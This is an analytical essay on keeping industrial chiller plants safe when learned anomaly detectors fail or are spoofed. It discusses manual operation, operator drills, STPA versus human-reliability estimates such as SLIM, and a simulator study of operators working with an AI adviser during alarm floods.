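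Few organisations expect to sustain manual operation for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure is second-hand and based on self-assessment, and it may understate what plants can do, since some of the other 85 percent could perhaps run part of their operations manually for longer.

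Still, two days is short compared with many recoveries. Hoffman, writing for SANS about its 2025 survey, reports that organisations detect nearly half of incidents within 24 hours, but almost a fifth take more than a month to remediate. The Australian guidance *CI Fortify* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. However, isolation is easier than manual operation because the automatic controls in the isolated systems can keep working.

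Staffing explains much of the difficulty. Suppose manual operation of the chillers needs two extra people on each eight-hour shift. Two days would take 12 extra person-shifts, which overtime could cover, but 30 days would take 180. The plant could reduce the extra staffing by running fewer chillers, so management should decide in advance which buildings lose cooling first.

Operators also have to remember how to run the cooling manually. One day of manual operation each quarter would provide 12 operator-shifts of practice a year, or one for each of the 12 operators. That is very little for a skill they might need in an emergency, but without such days they would get no practice at all. The practice should take place in mild weather with spare chillers available, because a mistake could interrupt the cooling. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical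 Infrastructure Resilience* notes that CISA wants tabletop exercises and drills as well as written plans.

There is little good evidence that drills work. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that organisations practising realistic incident response were 1.7 times as likely to report strong preparedness. Dragos sells industrial security products, the measure is self-reported, and organisations with bigger budgets may both practise more and feel better prepared. SANS, which sells courses, argues that joint exercises help plant and security teams develop a shared understanding of the risks. That seems plausible, and two teams that had never spoken to each other would find P-5 hard to follow.

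Experiments on automation bias found that training and instructions did not prevent it, so drills should do more than tell operators the detector can fail. In P-6, operators should have to find the fault with the meter and stop the machine while someone times them. They could do this safely on a simulator or a chiller already out of service. Four drills a year would also give each operator more experience of a wrong detector than real attacks are likely to.

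### Whether a person in the loop can do the check

CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and recommends that a person review the automation's recommendations before any important action. It argues that operators add context, catch errors and stay in practice. In the second survey by Asiri and colleagues, 95 percent of 20 security professionals supported keeping a human in the loop when detecting signs of intrusion, and 60 percent thought human analysts detected anomalies better than automated systems. These results reflect participants' opinions, mostly about work like their own, and do not measure how well anyone performs.

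Critics can object that this gives operators a check they have no means to perform. The chiller detector cannot stop a machine, so it always relies on operators to act, and this arrangement failed in both the night-shift and August scenarios. Operators may not know what kind of detector they have. Help Net Security reports that researchers in Aachen compared ways of preparing sensor data for detectors and found that different methods scored best on accuracy, recall (the share of attacks caught) and combined measures of timing and detection. Buyers cannot tell which measure a vendor favoured, although the choice affects both missed attacks and false alarms. CISA itself says it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology.

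The means to confirm an attack are often missing too. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, fewer than 10 percent of operational technology networks have network monitoring. It adds that 30 percent of the cases Dragos responded to in 2025 began with a "hunch" that something was wrong, and that in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack.

The objection is a strong reason not to ask operators whether an attack is under way. It applies less to asking them whether the compressor is in danger, because a person with a vibration meter can answer that without network data. The chiller procedure should ask operators only about the compressor and leave the security team to decide whether there is an attack.

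Besides assigning responsibility, CISA's guidance recommends other sensors, training and clear procedures. The objection applies mainly to plants that assign responsibility without installing the sensors. But CISA lists increased trust as a benefit of human involvement without saying that trust should rise only if the system's performance justifies it.

In STPA-Sec, a controller needs suitable feedback and enough time to act in order to enforce a constraint. The plant should therefore test each check it assigns to the operator by stating the instrument, the time available and the operator's authority to stop the machine. If it cannot state all three, the flaw lies in the design or in a management decision. If overexcitation can destroy a generator in 12 seconds, whoever decides whether to buy the $6,000 relay is responsible for safety.

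## Whether written scenarios suffice or operator trust must be measured

A written scenario was enough to write P-2, the rule that operators must take a reading at the machine before they dismiss an alarm, without any measurements. The scenario showed how an operator could dismiss a true alarm from the desk, and the rule blocks that scenario. But the scenario cannot show how often operators would follow the rule at four in the morning, or how many compressors the rule would save.

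Leveson and colleagues, who developed STPA, hold that probabilities of human error are misleading and that analysts should go directly from scenarios to constraints. Human-reliability analysts, who estimate how often people fail at particular tasks, reply that a plant cannot rank its constraints without those estimates.

### The case against error rates

Leveson mainly argues that operators' behaviour depends on the system around them, including its displays, procedures and management pressure. A failure rate taken out of that context does not describe any real operator. The operators on Monday and Tuesday nights received the same alarm but responded in opposite ways because only one knew about the refit. A failure rate of 50 percent would be accurate for the pair but would not explain why they responded differently.

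Averages are even less useful against an attacker who can wait for a busy night. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators fail to notice a problem in time on 1 percent of quiet nights and 60 percent of busy ones, and that one night in 20 is busy. The average failure rate is about 4 percent, but the rate on the nights this attacker chooses is 60 percent.

Low estimates can also remove a scenario from the analysis. An analyst who multiplies a small chance of attack by a small chance of operator error may conclude that the plant can ignore the scenario, even if a $20 change to a procedure would have blocked it.

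### The case for error rates

Constraints compete for money and for the same operator's time. In the Dutch port study, Phillips and colleagues found more than 400 scenarios but designed only 29 measures. Any team choosing among constraints makes assumptions about which failures are common, and writing those assumptions down as rates at least lets others challenge them.

This is a good argument, but many decisions don't require a precise rate. Rough figures were enough to justify the generator's relay, and a limit on muting an alarm costs almost nothing. For a more expensive constraint, analysts can work out the rate at which the decision would change, then ask whether anyone could measure it.

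Under P-2, for example, checking 526 false alarms a year at $100 each costs about $52,600. With one attack a year, a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks, and a $500,000 compressor, checks could save at most $450,000 a year on average. If operators would otherwise dismiss every alarm, P-2 pays for itself when more than about 12 percent of checks after a true alarm lead to a shutdown in time. A simulator study could estimate that percentage.

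With one attack in ten years, however, P-2 would cost more than it saved even if every check succeeded. The result depends at least as much on how often attacks happen as on how often operators fail, and measuring operators provides no information about attack frequency.

### Joining STPA to a reliability method

Some analysts combine the two approaches. The study of autonomous ships in the survey by Qi and colleagues combines STPA with the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM). STPA can identify the human actions that matter, and SLIM can estimate how likely people are to get them wrong, using expert judgements about working conditions. The survey also lists a hybrid for mobile robots that uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which ranks options by comparing them in pairs and needs no error rates.

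In SLIM, experts choose the factors that affect a task, give each a weight w, and rate the present conditions r from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights add up to 1. A common form of the calculation is

SLI = Σ wᵢrᵢ

log₁₀ p = a × SLI + b

SLI is the success likelihood index and p is the probability of error. Analysts find a and b from two tasks with known error rates. The following figures for the chiller operator's response to a true alarm are invented.

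| Factor | Weight | Rating in June | Rating after July's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the display | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time available | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Workload | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The detector's recent record | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Index** | | **0.66** | **0.45** |

If people fail 10 percent of the time at a task with an index of 0.3 and 0.1 percent of the time at one with an index of 0.9, then a is about −3.33 and b is 0. With these values, the chance that the operator fails to act rises from 0.6 percent in June to 3.2 percent after July.

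The method correctly predicts that a poor detector record makes failure more likely, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Even if the record had the worst possible rating, the chance of failure would rise only to about 4 percent. If operators matched their responses to the alarms' reliability, as most people did in the laboratory, they would ignore more than 99 percent of alarms. Because the method adds factors together, it poorly represents a factor that can by itself make people stop responding. Experts could give the record a much larger weight, but they would then be adding their own opinion about trust to the calculation.

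SLIM may still be useful for ranking possible changes. In this example, raising the display's rating to 0.9 would halve the estimated chance of failure from 3.2 to 1.6 percent, and restoring the detector's record to its June rating would reduce it to 0.6 percent. The order of these two changes depends on the weights and ratings but not on the two reference tasks. A team could use the ranking to decide what to examine first without assuming that 3.2 percent is accurate for its operators.

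Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, object that human-reliability methods require several steps and expert assessment, and do not provide objective data specific to the situation. They propose using the records control systems already keep of operators' actions.

### How well STPA itself has done in tests

Relying on scenarios alone makes sense only if the method finds the important ones. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis (FTA) and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). FTA starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. FMEA lists how each component can fail and traces the consequences.

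The participants were 21 students in Stuttgart, most of them on master's courses and with little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven on the control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system, after two hours of training in that method. The experiment produced three group reports for each method.

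The researchers counted the software safety requirements in each report. "Recall" is one method's share of the requirements found by all three, and "coverage" is its share of the different types of requirement.

| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Coverage | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant. STPA took longest, but its groups found slightly more per minute than those using FMEA and about 45 percent more than those using FTA. Each session lasted two hours, so some STPA groups may have run out of time and found less than they could have. Students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

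The recall figures add up to 100 percent. They would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. The researchers most likely counted duplicates separately, so recall mainly shows which method produced the longest list. The types used to measure coverage came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

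Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA and a standard aerospace process to an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. This result is relevant to operators, but Leveson was evaluating a method she had developed.

Neither comparison checked its results against later accidents, so the comparisons support STPA for generating requirements but do not show that it finds the requirements that would prevent most losses. A longer list of constraints also strengthens the human-reliability analysts' argument, because the plant has more need to rank them.

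### A simulated plant with an AI adviser

The closest measurements of operators come from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the experiment. The simulator has 80 alarms and can produce both nuisance alarms and floods. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups of 23:

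- The baseline group had alarms without priorities and procedures on paper.
- The paper group had alarms coloured by priority and the same paper procedures.
- The screen group had prioritised alarms and procedures on screen.
- The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus an AI adviser.

The adviser used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, to detect a fault early and select the relevant steps of the procedure. A second model, trained by trial and error on the simulator, recommended an exact setting. The adviser showed this setting only if it fell within a range given by the probabilistic model, and otherwise showed just the range (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

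Each participant dealt with three equipment failures in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the easiest scenario, automatic pressure control failed on the methanol tank, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when a field operator was assumed to have repaired the fault.

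Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 participants. In both tank scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the screen group and had fewer alarms. In the flood, when participants most needed help, the only significant difference between these groups was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

Giving the alarms priorities reduced errors in the flood, compared with the baseline group (p = 0.034). However, this was one of 31 tests on this pair of groups, and one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

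They also fitted two statistical models to the results, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. The models give these chances of success in the two harder scenarios:

| Scenario and model | Baseline | Paper | Screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow backup, network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Slow backup, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
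| Alarm flood, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the flood, the network ranks the paper group first and the regression ranks the AI group first. The regression appears to treat the group as a number from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups, so it was very unlikely to rank the second group first. The network does not have this restriction. Direct tests found no significant difference in errors between the paper and screen groups or between the screen and AI groups, so the data do not show which design is best in a flood.

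### Predicting which operators will fail

Amazu and colleagues used the network to predict whether a participant would fail, from records such as the number of alarms and how many the participant acknowledged. It was right 89.5 percent of the time and predicted 77.8 percent of the failures. Always predicting success would have been right about 72 percent of the time.

The best predictor of failure was the number of alarms over the whole scenario. However, a participant who loses control of the plant causes more alarms, so this count partly reflects the failure it is used to predict. The next best predictor was the scenario the participant faced. How quickly participants first reacted did not predict failure.

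The higher figure of 95.8 percent comes from Abbas and colleagues, who studied 47 participants with on-screen procedures, some of whom also had the adviser. The figure applies only to the alarm flood. They used a hidden Markov model, which uses data to infer how a system moves between states that nobody can observe directly. Each second, the model assigned the participant to one of three states based on the plant's readings, its alarms and the participant's actions. They then compared these states with the actual outcomes and found that one corresponded to failure.

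The study describes no test on participants whose data the model had not already used, so 95.8 percent may only show how well the model fits this group. The network estimates that about two-thirds of these participants would have failed in the flood, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right about two-thirds of the time. In the examples shown, the warning state does appear well before the failure, which would be useful if it also worked for new operators.

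A plant that installed such a predictor would add another learned detector, with its own misses and false alarms, to its control structure. The network wrongly predicted failure in about 6 percent of successful runs. If operators failed in one real event in 1,000, only about 1.3 percent of its warnings would be correct. A supervisor could learn to ignore them, as the chiller operators did in July.

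### An adviser that was always right

These experiments had no attacker. The faults were equipment failures, the adviser detected them correctly, and Abbas and colleagues treated its recommended settings as optimal. Following the adviser was therefore always sensible, so the results cannot distinguish participants who trusted it for good reasons from those who would have followed it even when it was wrong.

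Some findings suggest that the distinction matters. After the first critical alarm, participants with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. In the detailed results, they also scored lower on situational awareness (how well they understood what was happening), although the abstract reports an increase. Perhaps they needed to understand less because the advice was good, but they would then be poorly prepared if an attacker corrupted it.

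Asking operators how much they trust an AI adviser may not reveal whether they will follow its advice. One participant ignored the AI, relied on the screen procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant thought the advice would have led to a better result. One case proves little, but it is a reason to measure what operators do as well as what they say.

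### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment has no published counterpart among the studies described here. It would test the silent and noisy scenarios with trained plant operators on a chiller simulator. The researchers would script the detector's alarms, so nobody would need to attack a real detector.

Each operator would work ten four-hour shifts, starting boilers and making rounds. The researchers would tell them how reliable the detector had been in tests. On the last shift, the detector's behaviour would change without warning.

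| | Earlier shifts | Last shift | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent test** | The detector catches 19 of 20 ordinary faults | The compressor settles at a critical speed and the detector stays silent | Operators with no learned detector |
| **Noisy test** | The detector raises 60 false alarms and no true ones | The compressor's speed swings and the detector raises a true alarm | Operators whose earlier alarms were mostly true |

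Sixty false alarms in a row is realistic. If one alarm in 585 is true, a run of 60 would contain a true one only about 10 percent of the time. The false alarms would come from disturbed readings on a healthy chiller, as they would in an attack. In the silent test, the screen would show the true speed and a round would reveal the vibration, so operators would have a fair chance to find the fault.

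The main outcome would be the time from the start of the hazard until the operator stopped the right chiller. If the compressor failed first, the researchers would keep the result and record that the operator had not acted by then. They would also count unnecessary shutdowns, because an operator who stopped a chiller at every alarm would score well on time alone. Records of skipped rounds, muted alarms and readings taken at the machine would show where the response failed.

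The experiment could also test the disagreement over error rates. In the silent test, half the operators would face the fault at a random moment and half while starting a boiler. If both groups took about the same time, a single error rate would be a reasonable summary. If the operators starting a boiler took much longer, an average would understate what an attacker who waits for a busy moment could achieve, as Leveson's argument implies.

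The main difficulty is finding enough operators. Each can be surprised only once, because after the last shift they will know that the detector can mislead them. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another stop the chiller in time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 39 operators in each group, or 156 for the four groups, which is every operator from 13 plants the size of the chiller plant. Comparing the busy and quiet halves reliably would require more operators.

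Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they would probably check more often than they do at work. If they still skipped rounds or ignored alarms, that would be strong evidence of a problem in real control rooms, whereas prompt shutdowns would be weaker evidence that operators act safely at work.
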